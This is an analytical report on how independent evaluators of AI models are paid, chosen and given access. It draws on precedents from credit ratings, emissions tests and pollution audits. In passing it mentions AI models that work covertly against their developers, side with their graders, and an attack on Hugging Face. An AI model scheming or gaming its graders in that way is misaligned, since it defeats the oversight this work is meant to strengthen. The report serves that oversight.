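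The harm comes from hiding the failures, not from using three evaluators. Suppose one in five models that seek a certificate is unsafe, and evaluators pass every safe model:

| What the developer does | Chance that a model with a published pass is unsafe |
|---|---|
| Hires one evaluator and publishes the verdict | 4.8% |
| Hires three and publishes a pass if it gets one | 10.9% |
| Hires three, publishes every verdict, and all are passes | 0.2% |

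Many real evaluators use similar tests, so their errors are not fully independent. This makes shopping around for a pass less rewarding, but it also makes three published passes weaker evidence.

Kalkar and colleagues point out that an evaluator hoping for repeat business has a reason to interpret doubtful evidence in the client's favour. If strict evaluators lose clients to lenient ones, even evaluators that would prefer to be strict may relax their standards.

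### Models in which competition backfires

Skreta and Veldkamp (2008) argue in *Ratings Shopping and Asset Complexity* that honest ratings can become biased as products grow more complex. In their model, each agency's forecast is right on average, but issuers can choose which one to publish. This inflates ratings just as publishing the higher-scoring of two equally good model variants inflates a benchmark score, by 0.56 standard deviations on average if the errors are independent. If complexity raises the typical error from one point to ten, the bias grows from about half a point, which investors might never notice, to 5.6 points.

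Issuers had paid for ratings since the 1970s, but the upward bias became obvious only after they began selling much more complicated products. Skreta and Veldkamp identify that complexity as the trigger, which could explain why issuer-pays seemed to work for decades. Their result depends on investors who don't allow for the ratings they never see. AI evaluation may be growing more complex too, since evaluators have more room to disagree about an agent's work over several hours than about its answers to multiple-choice questions.

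*The Credit Ratings Game* (Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro, 2010) also allows agencies to lie. In its model, an investment is equally likely to be good or bad, and an agency's private signal about it is correct with probability e. The agency receives its fee only if the issuer publishes the rating. Some investors understand this conflict of interest, while others take ratings at face value. If an investment with a good rating defaults, the agency loses reputation worth R.

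Good investments in the model never default, and bad ones default with probability p. An agency with a bad signal therefore gains by giving a good rating when:

fee > e × p × R

Suppose e is 0.8, p is 10% and R is $10 million. The expected loss from lying is $800,000, so the agency won't lie for a $500,000 fee. If defaults become half as likely during a boom, the expected loss falls to $400,000 and the agency lies.

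Bolton and colleagues find that, under a broad range of assumptions, two rating agencies produce a less efficient market than one. Two ratings could give investors more information, but the issuer buys only the favourable ones. In a two-period version of the model, where agencies' reputations depend on their record, one agency is always better than two. Agencies are also more likely to inflate ratings for issuers that bring them more business.

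Lizzeri's conclusion is more hopeful because he assumes that certifiers can't lie and that buyers interpret a missing certificate sensibly. The market for AI certificates would probably be closer to the one Bolton and colleagues describe, since developers control much of what becomes public and many buyers can't judge a test. Reputation may also restrain AI evaluators less than it restrains rating agencies. Investors can hardly miss a default, but a hospital may never learn that Heron delayed a patient's care, which makes p very small.

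### Credit ratings before 2008

Before the financial crisis, banks bundled risky mortgages into securities and paid agencies to rate them. A bank that failed to get the top rating, AAA, from one agency could try another. Skreta and Veldkamp quote Tom McGuire, a former head of Moody's, describing this practice. Many AAA securities collapsed in value when house prices collapsed.

Bolton and colleagues summarise several studies that fit their model. Becker and Milbourn found that the quality of corporate bond ratings declined as a third agency, Fitch, competed more strongly with the two market leaders. Griffin and Tang found that agencies often adjusted the output of their own risk models in ways that tended to raise ratings. Other researchers found that large issuers of complex securities received more favourable ratings than small ones.

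None of these studies was an experiment, and incentives weren't the only cause of the failure. The president of Standard & Poor's told Congress that its historical data and assumptions had led it to badly underestimate what could happen. An honest agency with the same data might have made many of the same mistakes.

Credit rating is probably the closest precedent for certifying frontier models, because the rated products were complex and a few clients brought most of the business. In one official sample of subprime mortgage deals, 12 arrangers accounted for 80% of the business. There are fewer frontier AI developers than that, so losing one could hurt an evaluator even more.

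Regulation also increased demand for high ratings. Some investors could buy only highly rated securities, so they had less reason to ask whether a rating was right. A law that protected developers from lawsuits if they held a certificate from any licensed evaluator could have a similar effect.

### Emissions tests in New York

Evidence from car emissions tests isolates the effect of competition better. Drivers in New York State choose where to have their cars tested, but the state fixes the price, so stations can't compete by charging less. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) analysed 28 million tests at 11,423 stations between 2007 and 2010 to find out whether stations competed through leniency instead.

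The researchers counted each station's rivals within 0.2 miles and compared pass rates, allowing for each car's make, model, age and mileage, and for the neighbourhood. Each extra rival was associated with a pass rate about 0.09 percentage points higher. This is a small change, but only 7% of cars failed, so with each extra rival, about one in every 80 cars that would otherwise have failed seems to have passed.

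Several comparisons suggest that competition was the cause:

- Stations that tested only their own organisation's vehicles, such as a utility's vans, did not become more lenient when they had more neighbours.
- Each rival raised the pass rate by about 0.25 points for cars made before 2001, whose tests were easier to manipulate, but had almost no effect for newer cars.
- Each rival raised the pass rate by about 0.29 points at stations in their first year, compared with 0.07 at established ones.

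Without nearby rivals, new stations had a pass rate about one percentage point lower than established stations. At the estimated rates, they would be more lenient than established stations only with five or more rivals nearby.

The stations had a strong motive to pass cars. A test cost $11 or about $27, depending on the area, whereas servicing and repairing a fairly new Jeep could cost over $2,200 a year. Drivers whose cars failed were 11% less likely to return to the same station the next year. Still, Bennett and colleagues inferred fraud from patterns in pass rates and didn't observe it directly. They also couldn't assign rivals to stations at random, so unmeasured differences between places may explain part of the result.

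The finding about older cars is worrying for AI because AI evaluators have much more discretion than a mechanic with a diagnostic computer. A lenient evaluator could spend four days instead of 20 trying to elicit a dangerous ability, then truthfully report that it had found none.

But AI developers have more to gain from a failed test than drivers do. Heron's developer wants to know about faults that could embarrass it after launch, so it has good reason to pay for a demanding private test. The pressure for leniency should be greatest when a test is mainly a way to get a certificate.

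### Pollution audits in Gujarat

In New York, drivers always chose the tester, but an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat changed who chose a factory's auditor. The state required highly polluting factories to hire a private auditor every year. To keep auditors honest, it already required them to renew their certification every two years and barred audit firms from working for the same factory for more than three years in a row.

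The audits were still unreliable. Under the usual system, auditors reported that 7% of the factories they tested exceeded the limit for airborne particles, while independent checks found that 59% did. Nearly three quarters of the auditors' readings were just below the limit. Factories paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit, although a proper one cost roughly 40,000 at a textile plant, the most common type in the study. Auditors could apparently charge so little because they skipped measurements.

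Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the state regulator on a two-year experiment covering 473 factories. They randomly chose about half of them for a new system with four parts:

1. The researchers assigned an auditor to each factory at random.
2. A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a modest profit.
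3. Independent engineering colleges repeated 20% of the readings, without warning.
4. In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Under the old system, about 29% of readings falsely showed that a factory met the standard. The new system reduced these by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more pollution under the new one, so the change can't be due entirely to better auditors joining the scheme.

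The factories also reduced their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average. Most of the reduction came from the dirtiest factories, which faced the harshest penalties. The share of readings that met the standard hardly changed.

The experiment is strong evidence that auditors respond to incentives, but the researchers tested all the reforms together. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonuses began, which suggests that the bonuses helped, but the researchers did not introduce them at random. They also didn't vary the number of competing auditors, so the experiment shows that changing how auditors compete helps, but not whether having fewer of them would.

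Repeating a test works as well for Heron's missed messages as for chimney smoke, because a second evaluator could run the same version on a fresh sample and compare the failure rates. It works less well for a judgement such as METR's view of Anthropic's risk report, because two careful reviewers might reasonably disagree. Gujarat's regulator could also act on accurate reports by cutting off a factory's electricity. A fund for AI evaluations would have less effect if nobody acted on the results.

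### Which remedies address which problem?

In 2008 the three main credit rating agencies agreed with New York's attorney general, Andrew Cuomo, that issuers would pay a fixed fee in advance, whatever the rating. In the model by Bolton and colleagues, this removes the incentive to inflate ratings, but issuers can still shop for favorable ones. It may also weaken the incentive to do careful work, so they recommend oversight of the agencies' methods. Outside the model, an evaluator paid in advance may still hope for next year's contract. New York's emissions stations also charged fixed prices, but they competed by being lenient because drivers could choose among them.

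Bolton and colleagues would also require agencies to disclose every rating that an issuer requests. For AI, the developer and evaluator could enter each test in a public register before it begins, listing the model version, the claim and the date, then add the result even if they abandon the test. The hospital group could then see that Heron had passed one test out of three. Until such a register exists, the group could ask Heron's developer for a signed list of every evaluator it had approached.

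A register would not reveal whether a developer had informally asked evaluators how strict they would be before hiring one. It might also discourage useful private testing if developers had to publish every fault they found. One solution is to register only tests meant to support a certificate. Developers would have to declare each test's purpose in advance, because otherwise they could relabel any failed test as private research.

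If a third body chooses the evaluator, a reputation for leniency no longer attracts clients. The developer could still offer the evaluator other work or a bribe. The evaluator could also do a poor job, particularly if the fee didn't cover a good one.

Back-checks, which repeat some of the tests, can deter both dishonesty and laziness if the penalty is large enough. Suppose an evaluator would gain $100,000 from a lenient verdict and faces a 20% chance of a back-check that would certainly expose it. The penalty must exceed $500,000 to make leniency unprofitable. If the chance is only 2%, the penalty must exceed $5 million, which could bankrupt a small evaluator.

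Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts of their reform depended on one another. Without back-checks, for example, factories could have undermined the higher fees with side payments. This is an argument for combining the remedies, though their experiment couldn't show how much each contributed.

### Two plans for a common fund

Two proposals would bring several of these remedies to AI. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, July 2025) suggested an AI Assessment Fund that leading developers would join voluntarily. In November 2026, Kalkar and colleagues proposed a compulsory fund for IVOs.

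| | AI Assessment Fund (Koivula and Tlaie) | IVO fund (Kalkar and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Who pays | Leading AI companies, perhaps 0.05% of their capital spending on general-purpose AI, with some philanthropy | AI developers at first, and later companies that use AI, on a sliding scale |
| Obligation | Voluntary | Set by law, with payment in advance |
| Who runs it | An independent nonprofit, with advice from industry and civil society | An administrator that neither companies nor IVOs help to govern |
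| Who chooses the evaluator | The fund, with rotation after a set period | The administrator, overseen by an independent committee; a company can object only to a conflict of interest or a lack of qualifications |
| How evaluators earn their pay | The fund pays them, on terms the proposal doesn't specify | They complete agreed stages of work, whatever the verdict |
| Checks on quality | Entry requirements, approved methods and a protected way to report interference | Reviews of random, high-stakes and disputed cases, plus a reserve for repeating tests |

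Koivula and Tlaie estimate that their levy would raise roughly $10 million to $50 million from a top company. Even the lower figure would pay for at least 16 limited audits at the prices Brundage and colleagues estimate. But capital spending is an awkward basis for the levy, because a developer that rents its computers may have little capital spending.

The voluntary plan could start sooner. Koivula and Tlaie want the Frontier Model Forum to recruit the founding members and provide the initial funding, perhaps by expanding its AI Safety Fund. But the Forum's members are the companies that need assessing, and any of them could leave after a bad result. Rotating evaluators offers limited protection, since Gujarat already had a three-year limit when its auditors were reporting false readings.

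Kalkar and colleagues' proposal deals with more of these problems. Companies couldn't withdraw their money or choose a lenient evaluator. IVOs would bid with a plan for each test, and the administrator would compare prices only among bids that met its technical requirements. That should prevent the very cheap, worthless audits seen in Gujarat. IVOs would still compete for the administrator's approval, because the quality of their past work would affect their chances of getting more.

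The plan leaves out the accuracy bonus that seems to have helped in Gujarat. The administrator would instead pay for completed stages of work without seeing the findings, to protect its impartiality. A separate oversight body would judge quality and could order an IVO to redo poor work at its own expense. This arrangement avoids paying evaluators to find as many faults as possible. Where a second team can repeat a test, the fund could still pay a bonus for results that match.

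The precedents for such a fund are also weaker than they appear. Kalkar and colleagues cite the US Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which collects compulsory fees from companies to pay for supervising auditors. But the companies still hire and pay those auditors. Drug companies' fees help pay for reviews by a government agency, not by competing private firms. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority is a closer parallel, because it can appoint an outside reviewer and make the firm under review pay. In 2013, Duflo and colleagues knew of no enacted reform that had fundamentally changed the incentives of third-party auditors.

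With a single fund, an evaluator that displeased the fund's administrator might have few other customers, so political pressure on the administrator could affect every verdict. Kalkar and colleagues propose yearly financial audits, an appeals process and a public body to approve the fund's budget. These safeguards would help, but they would also add procedures, and leading developers release new models about every two months. If bidding took six weeks, a new model could be close to replacement before its test began.

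The shortage of evaluators may be the most immediate obstacle. Gujarat had between 34 and 42 private audit firms in each year of the experiment, all certified to do the same job. The field of AI evaluation has perhaps a few dozen organisations, and only a handful can test a model's knowledge of dangerous pathogens. If only two were qualified and one had recently worked for the developer, the fund would have no real choice. Kalkar and colleagues would set aside part of the fund for training and new entrants, but those evaluators would need time to become good enough to test frontier models.

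## How independent are evaluators of the companies they test?

A common fund could stop Heron's developer from choosing and paying its evaluator, but the developer would still control most of what the evaluator needs. The developer could limit access to the model, set a short deadline, object to parts of the report and offer jobs to the evaluator's staff. An evaluator can therefore be financially independent of a developer but still depend on it in other ways. METR, for example, refuses money from AI companies but can't do much of its work without their models.

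### Money and ownership

An evaluator may have other business with the company it tests. Koivula and Tlaie cite Arthur Andersen, the auditor of the energy company Enron. Andersen also earned millions in consulting fees from Enron, and it ignored signs of fraud to avoid upsetting its client.

Accenture has a similar conflict of interest. It promotes Anthropic's tools to other businesses, and its specialist AI business, Faculty, is due to evaluate Anthropic's models from inside the company. A harsh report could make the tools harder to sell. Faculty may still be rigorous, but readers of a favourable report couldn't rule out leniency. Faculty's chief executive, Marc Warner, told Reuters that independence is critical because evaluators are useful only if people can trust their reports.

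Goodfire, a company that studies models' internal workings, has ties to two rival developers. Anthropic invested $1 million in it in 2025, and OpenAI named it an embedded assessor in November 2026. OpenAI had discussed buying Goodfire that summer for more than $5 billion, over four times its February valuation, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 与 Goodfire 达成 AI 安全合作，此前曾探讨超 50 亿美元收购*, which cites The Information. Goodfire's managers thought the company could be worth more if it stayed independent and had several developers as customers. Anthropic's $1 million investment probably gives it little influence. The hope of more business from OpenAI, or of another offer, could influence Goodfire far more, and a list of shareholders wouldn't reveal that hope.

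A sponsor can also gain an advantage by seeing the test. OpenAI paid for most of the original problems in FrontierMath, Epoch AI's mathematics benchmark, and could see most of them and their solutions. Epoch's agreement with OpenAI prevented it from revealing this until about the time OpenAI announced a record FrontierMath score for its o3 model, in December 2024. Some of the mathematicians who wrote the problems hadn't known who was paying. OpenAI had made only a verbal promise not to train on the problems.

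Epoch later admitted that it should have been more open. It arranged to withhold from OpenAI the solutions to 50 problems, and promised to tell contributors about industry funding before they started work. Withholding these solutions lets Epoch check whether OpenAI's models do suspiciously well on the other problems, but Epoch can't use them to tell whether seeing so much of the benchmark helped OpenAI decide what to work on.

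Donations protect METR from some of these pressures. In August 2026 METR announced that it had raised around $71 million in commitments in six months, more than eight times its entire 2025 budget. But AI companies give it free access and tokens, which it uses for research and engineering as well as evaluations. A company that withdrew its free tokens could therefore disrupt work unrelated to its own assessment.

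### Access and time

SecureBio's test of OpenAI's Astra, which NPR reported, shows how a developer's timetable can limit an evaluation. SecureBio was promised five days and got four, but an independent evaluation often needs 20, so the original agreement mattered more than the lost day. SecureBio could have refused those terms, but OpenAI might then have released the model without SecureBio's findings. By disclosing the shortfall, SecureBio at least let readers judge how much weight to give its results.

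METR and Redwood Research also started with too little time when they investigated the attack on Hugging Face. They planned to spend two days at OpenAI but made three visits totaling six days. Reuters reports that they received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after they pointed out gaps in the data.

The researchers had AI agents read the records for them. One of the researchers, Ryan Greenblatt, later wrote that the agents' work was often wrong, overconfident or hard to understand, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). With more days on site, the researchers could have checked more of that work themselves.

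### What AEF-1 requires

The 20-day figure comes from AEF-1, a voluntary standard whose full title is *Minimum Operating Conditions for Independent Third Party AI Evaluations*. The AI Evaluator Forum, a network of outside evaluators, published it in December 2025. Transluce founded and chairs the Forum, according to Transluce's *Governance* page. AEF-1 includes a checklist that evaluators can fill in and publish with their findings.

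SecureBio, which helped write the standard, describes its own practices under five headings taken from the standard. Adan and colleagues give more detail on the requirements for access and autonomy.

| Part of AEF-1 | What it requires | What SecureBio does |
|---|---|---|
| Access and resources | Open-ended questioning of the model at least, and ideally access to its internals, with enough time and computing for exploratory tests | Requests versions without safety filters or safety training, and says publicly if its access was inadequate |
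| Conflicts of interest | The developer doesn't control the evaluator, and the evaluator discloses potential conflicts | Sometimes charges companies for its costs, but never accepts money that depends on the results |
| Analytic autonomy | The evaluator decides the scope, methods and presentation of results | Shows developers its reports in advance so that they can identify confidential business information |
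| Methods and results | Enough detail for readers to interpret the findings | Lists the tests, tools, settings, model versions and period of access |
| Sensitive information | Redactions protect dangerous or confidential material | Doesn't let developers hide unfavourable findings, and says whether redactions affect its conclusions |

The clauses on conflicts of interest are the most contested. Section 2.2 states that the developer "did not exercise organizational or financial control over the evaluator". Section 2.4 requires the evaluator to disclose potential conflicts relevant to the evaluation, including whether the developer's competitors hold shares in the evaluator (item 3) and whether anyone working on the evaluation also works for the developer or a direct competitor (item 5).

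Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, argues that these clauses have many gaps. The fifth item doesn't cover people who have just left the developer, have recently advised it or are considering a job offer from it. By comparison, the journal PNAS asks authors about competing interests from the previous 48 months. Section 2.2 doesn't stop a developer from controlling the evaluator that tests its rival. The checklist's specific questions would also miss shares an evaluator had given to a sister, or an AI investment held by one of the evaluator's donors.

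Section 2.4 has a general requirement to disclose relevant conflicts, so a conscientious evaluator would probably mention most of these ties anyway. But a checklist is meant to catch what people forget or prefer not to mention. Adding questions about the last four years, job offers and donors' investments would make it harder for an evaluator to satisfy AEF-1 on paper while hiding a real conflict.

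### Personal and intellectual ties

While METR was assessing Anthropic in autumn 2026, one of its evaluators was discussing a job with Anthropic. METR could still correctly answer "No" to the checklist's question about simultaneous employment, but it disclosed the talks separately, so readers could take them into account. Bak-Coleman also found that a researcher who had moved from OpenAI to METR worked on METR's Frontier Risk Report, which covered OpenAI. The report's AEF-1 checklist doesn't mention his earlier job.

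Staff moves between developers and evaluators are hard to avoid because few people outside the leading developers know how their systems work. A ban on former employees would leave evaluators with less expertise. It would be more practical to disclose recent jobs and keep anyone who is negotiating with a developer from working on its assessment. Heart specialists in the United States use a similar compromise when they write treatment guidelines. A panel member with a relevant tie to a company can join the discussion but can't vote on recommendations that the tie affects.

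Shared research can also tie an evaluator to a company, though less obviously. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) reports that Apollo worked with OpenAI on training methods meant to prevent scheming before it began its current assessment of the company. Apollo may share OpenAI's assumptions about which dangers matter, and may find it uncomfortable to conclude that a method it helped study had failed. But their joint work has produced unwelcome findings, such as models' growing tendency to side with the grader. An evaluator with no history at OpenAI might notice different problems, but it would need longer to learn how the company's systems work.

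### The promises of September 2026

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower development of advanced AI and promised to embed outside evaluators in his company. Embedded evaluators work inside a developer with access close to an employee's. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, quickly endorsed the idea and promised evaluators "employee-like access", according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). Leading AI companies later committed more generally to outside evaluation in an accord with the White House.

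Neither promise settled the terms. Six days after Amodei's announcement, the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) set out five demands in an open letter:

- The company should not own or govern its evaluators, have other significant business with them, or make their payment depend on their findings.
- It should embed several organisations with different expertise and let them report their disagreements.
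- Evaluators should be able to publish their methods, findings and terms of access, subject to a time-limited process for redacting sensitive material.
- They should have protection from retaliation, including lawsuits, and funding that continues if they reach unflattering conclusions.
- They should have the same access as senior staff who carry out similar risk assessments, including private conversations with employees.

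Faculty would fail the first condition if Accenture's other work for Anthropic counts as significant business. More than 200 researchers have signed the letter, including Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI. Some signatories run evaluation companies or nonprofits that could compete with Accenture for this work, so they have an interest in strict conditions. That is a reason to examine the rule carefully, but the case of Enron's auditor shows why it is sensible.

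### Disputes over publication

The companies and the evaluators soon disagreed about who would control the reports. Two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that, as of 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish. Less than a month earlier, Amodei had said that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". The companies feared that evaluators could reveal trade secrets or take them to rivals.

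Anthropic replied that this description did not fit all of its discussions. It said evaluators it had worked with before controlled their own methods, criteria, conclusions and publications, but it reserved the right to approve reports by new evaluators. OpenAI said it wasn't seeking approval over the full text of reports, and that it usually redacted confidential information and let evaluators disclose whether it had made major redactions.

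These answers only partly settle the dispute, because the information a company most wants to protect may be what shows how dangerous a model is. Reuters also saw a contract that could prevent an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the company's consent. If "confidential" covers everything a company hasn't announced, a right to redact can give the company nearly as much control over the report as a right to approve it.

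### Anthropic's three tiers

By 15 October, Anthropic had become more open to the evaluators' demands. It said it was developing three levels of access, which Reuters describes as follows:

| Tier | Access | Publication | Who has it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Narrow investigations | Anthropic must approve | SecureBio |
| 2 | More information | No approval needed; evaluators can publicly challenge redactions | No evaluator named |
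| 3 | Close to an employee's | Similar to tier 2 | Six METR staff |

The six METR staff have Anthropic computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as the company's own risk assessors. They cannot see customers' data, legally privileged information or the design of the models. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings about risks, incidents and practices, though it can require narrow redactions. These terms come fairly close to meeting the Forum's fifth demand, but they apply to only one evaluator.

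SecureBio's position is weaker. It is reviewing the claims about chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, and Anthropic will decide afterwards whether to give it more access and freedom to publish. A company has good reason to test a new partner with less sensitive material first, but the arrangement also gives SecureBio a reason to please Anthropic. Anthropic could reduce this pressure by stating in advance what SecureBio must do to get the additional access and freedom, such as keeping information secure and meeting deadlines.

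METR has published one assessment based on unusually deep access, under an agreement that predates the embedded programme. Over about 11 weeks, it analysed Anthropic's internal data and interviewed staff. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reports METR's estimate that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks at about twice the rate of a year earlier. METR published this finding even though it was awkward for Anthropic, whose chief executive had just called for a slowdown.

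METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative for its main conclusions about risk. METR listed which important evidence it could and could not discuss.

Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could help other companies speed up too, which would make the risks worse. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces his statement. His second reason is serious, since METR itself is worried about faster development. But because of the redactions, the public has to trust METR's judgement instead of checking its reasoning. A second evaluator with access to the full report could check it without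 revealing the details to competitors.

### OpenAI and the Hugging Face report

The report on the Hugging Face attack raised a similar question about OpenAI's influence. OpenAI redacted nonpublic information from the report, and METR and Redwood changed its structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response to OpenAI's feedback. They disclosed these edits, stood by their findings and said that nothing else important to their conclusions had been removed.

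According to Reuters, they also said that concern that developers might stop inviting evaluators after serious incidents had partly shaped how they drafted, edited and redacted the report. The concern could have this effect without any threat from OpenAI. Changes of emphasis can also be harder to detect than redactions, because nothing in the published text marks where a criticism was softened. Even if evaluators couldn't publish an earlier draft, they could let readers judge such changes by giving it to an independent reviewer.

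In October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers who had been closely involved with the report: Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. OpenAI said they had broken its rules on accessing and handling sensitive company information. Balesni and Korbak believe OpenAI dismissed them for how they communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes. CNBC quotes Balesni as saying that former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried the company would search their personal phones.

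Outsiders can't tell from these accounts who is right. A company may be justified in dismissing someone who mishandles confidential information, but the dismissal can still frighten other employees who don't know what they are allowed to disclose. This matters because employees can tell evaluators about undocumented problems. Clear written rules on what staff may tell an evaluator would protect both the company's secrets and the employees who want to help.

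### OpenAI's embedded pilots

In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organisations that would work inside the company. Their terms differ considerably:

| Evaluator | What it will examine | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models work covertly against their developer, and whether safeguards would reveal it | Six staff for four months; OpenAI approves which employees they can speak to freely |
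| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a form of training by trial and reward | The work covers one run, which is narrower than METR's own proposal |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks; OpenAI approves the staff, and Transluce can't publish results on internal-only models |
| Goodfire | Models' internal activity during training | OpenAI's researchers are the main audience, though Goodfire will publish some findings |

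Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that its access isn't comparable to an employee's. Transluce takes no payment, but OpenAI supplies the computing, equipment and workspace. OpenAI also decides whether to grant requests for more access. Transluce can publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused, and it can take disputes to an oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. That committee will also receive Transluce's unredacted findings.

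Apollo can't publish information from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can verify it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how this limits its conclusions, according to thezvi in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. The rule could prevent false rumours from being published, but it could also let OpenAI keep an accurate warning out of the report if the only evidence came from staff.

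Critics say OpenAI hasn't kept Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, points out that none of the evaluators can read the company's internal Slack messages and that only two seem able to talk to employees. thezvi welcomes the pilots but notes that none of them checks whether OpenAI follows its safety commitments. Mother Jones, whose parent company has sued OpenAI, objects that OpenAI controls too much of what the evaluators can investigate.

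OpenAI replied that embedded evaluations have no agreed standards yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships. It also said that evaluators can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the approved list, as Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports. The pilots offer more time than SecureBio's four days with Astra, and Transluce and OpenAI plan a longer follow-up in early 2027. But the critics are right that the pilots fall well short of employee-like access.

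### Does better evidence justify greater dependence?

Evaluators need deep access to AI companies to answer some of the most important questions about them. METR couldn't have measured Anthropic's acceleration by testing its public models, because the best evidence was in unreleased models and internal records. Investigators of the Hugging Face attack likewise needed OpenAI's logs.

The more useful an evaluator's access is, the more the evaluator has to lose by upsetting the company. Rumman Chowdhury, who runs the evaluation company Humane Intelligence, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost". Some safeguards could make this dependence worse. The companies have discussed preventing evaluators embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time. This would make it harder for secrets to leak but leave an evaluator with fewer alternatives if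 the relationship went badly.

Deeper access is still worth having when a question can't be answered without it. Developers could make it safer by guaranteeing access for a fixed period, whatever the evaluator finds, and by letting someone outside management settle disputes. Evaluators could help by publishing the terms they accepted and the requests the company refused. Other organisations should continue to test public models without special access, since they can criticise a developer without the risk of losing it. The hospital group can do this with Heron by testing the version it buys on its own patients' messages. It can then publish the number of urgent messages Heron misses without needing the developer's approval.

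### Who is left out?

These arguments about access concern a small group of evaluators, mostly in the United States and Britain. Adan and colleagues examined 12 projects that evaluated AI in African settings or languages between 2022 and 2025. They separated control over the design of a test from control over the computers, data, funding and models needed to run it. They found three common arrangements:

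| Arrangement | Who designs the test | Who controls the resources | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extractive collaboration | Outsiders, sometimes with African input | Outsiders | Kenya's part in international tests of AI agents |
| Dependent innovation | African researchers | Outsiders, if the project uses such resources | AfroBench, which covers 64 African languages |
| Constrained independence | African researchers | African researchers, at least in part | Sunbird AI's speech recognition tests in Uganda |

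African researchers were highly independent in only two projects, where they controlled both the design and the resources. When they controlled only the design, their independence was at most partial. This is partly true by definition, because Adan and colleagues count the ability to run and repeat tests as part of independence. But some of the work was fragile. One benchmark, IrokoBench, depended on temporary computing credits from five providers. None of the projects documented access to a model before its release, so the researchers could identify problems only after the developer had decided to sell it.

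More computers would not solve every problem. Hospitals in five African countries supplied scans for a fetal ultrasound study led from Barcelona. African clinicians received credit for collecting the images, but no African institution designed the evaluation or did the analysis. The equipment was relatively cheap, since the study ran on a single consumer graphics chip, but the hospitals lacked the authority and specialist expertise to lead the work.

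The same division appeared in three joint exercises by government AI institutes. The institutes that led each exercise also ran the models and built the analysis tools. Neither Canada nor Kenya has a documented role in running models in any of them, so national wealth alone doesn't explain who was left out. The records don't show whether either country wanted a larger role.

The division may make mistakes harder to find. In the exercise on AI agents, automatic scoring was least reliable for Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili, and no Indian institute took part. People who speak these languages are best placed to notice when a grader misjudges an answer, but they had little control over the grading tools. Adan and colleagues recommend that every participant have direct access to the models and lead at least one part of the work. A Kenyan team could then fix a faulty Kiswahili grader and rerun the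 test on its own.

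## Who sets the standards for benchmarks and evaluators?

An evaluator with deep access and no ties to the developer can still choose a poor benchmark, run it badly or leave out details that readers need. Standards could prevent some of these mistakes, but no single body writes them for AI. Academics have written most of the advice on building benchmarks, government institutes have published guidance on running tests, and a group of researchers has created a common format for results. International standards for competence exist, but nobody has yet based an accreditation scheme for AI evaluators on them.

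### How to build a benchmark

Reuel, Hardy and colleagues (2024), in *BetterBench*, graded the benchmarks themselves. They reviewed the literature, interviewed more than 20 policymakers, developers, researchers and users of models, and drew up 46 criteria for four stages of a benchmark's life:

| Stage | Examples of criteria |
|---|---|
| Design | The designers define the ability they are testing, involve experts, and give the scores of humans and of random guessing |
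| Implementation | The code works, and a script reproduces the first published results |
| Documentation | The designers explain how they built the test, discuss its limits and report statistical significance |
| Maintenance | Someone checks that the code still works and responds to users' reports |

A benchmark gets 15 points for fully meeting a criterion, 10 for partly meeting it, 5 if its designers mention the issue without dealing with it, and 0 if they ignore it. At least two researchers scored each benchmark and had to agree on the result. They considered an average score of 10 or more for a stage to be reasonably good.

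In 2024, BetterBench scored 24 benchmarks and found large differences in quality. Most didn't report the statistical significance of their results or make them easy to replicate.

An average can hide a serious fault. A benchmark with full marks on ten of the 14 design criteria and zero on the other four would average 10.7 and count as reasonably good, even if one of those four was the definition of the ability it tests. Reuel and colleagues also left some important qualities out of the scores, including how easily a developer could game the benchmark, because these qualities depend on context or are hard for outsiders to check.

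Later researchers have focused on particular weaknesses. Bean and colleagues made eight recommendations on validity, and Zhu and colleagues wrote a checklist for agent benchmarks. *BenchMarker* (2026) examines multiple-choice tests. It surveyed 39 papers from 2013 to 2025 and found that 23% reported no quality control. Several of these had taken questions from human exams and assumed the questions were sound. Many of the 39 papers may predate *BetterBench*, so the survey can't show whether *BetterBench*'s advice changed anything.

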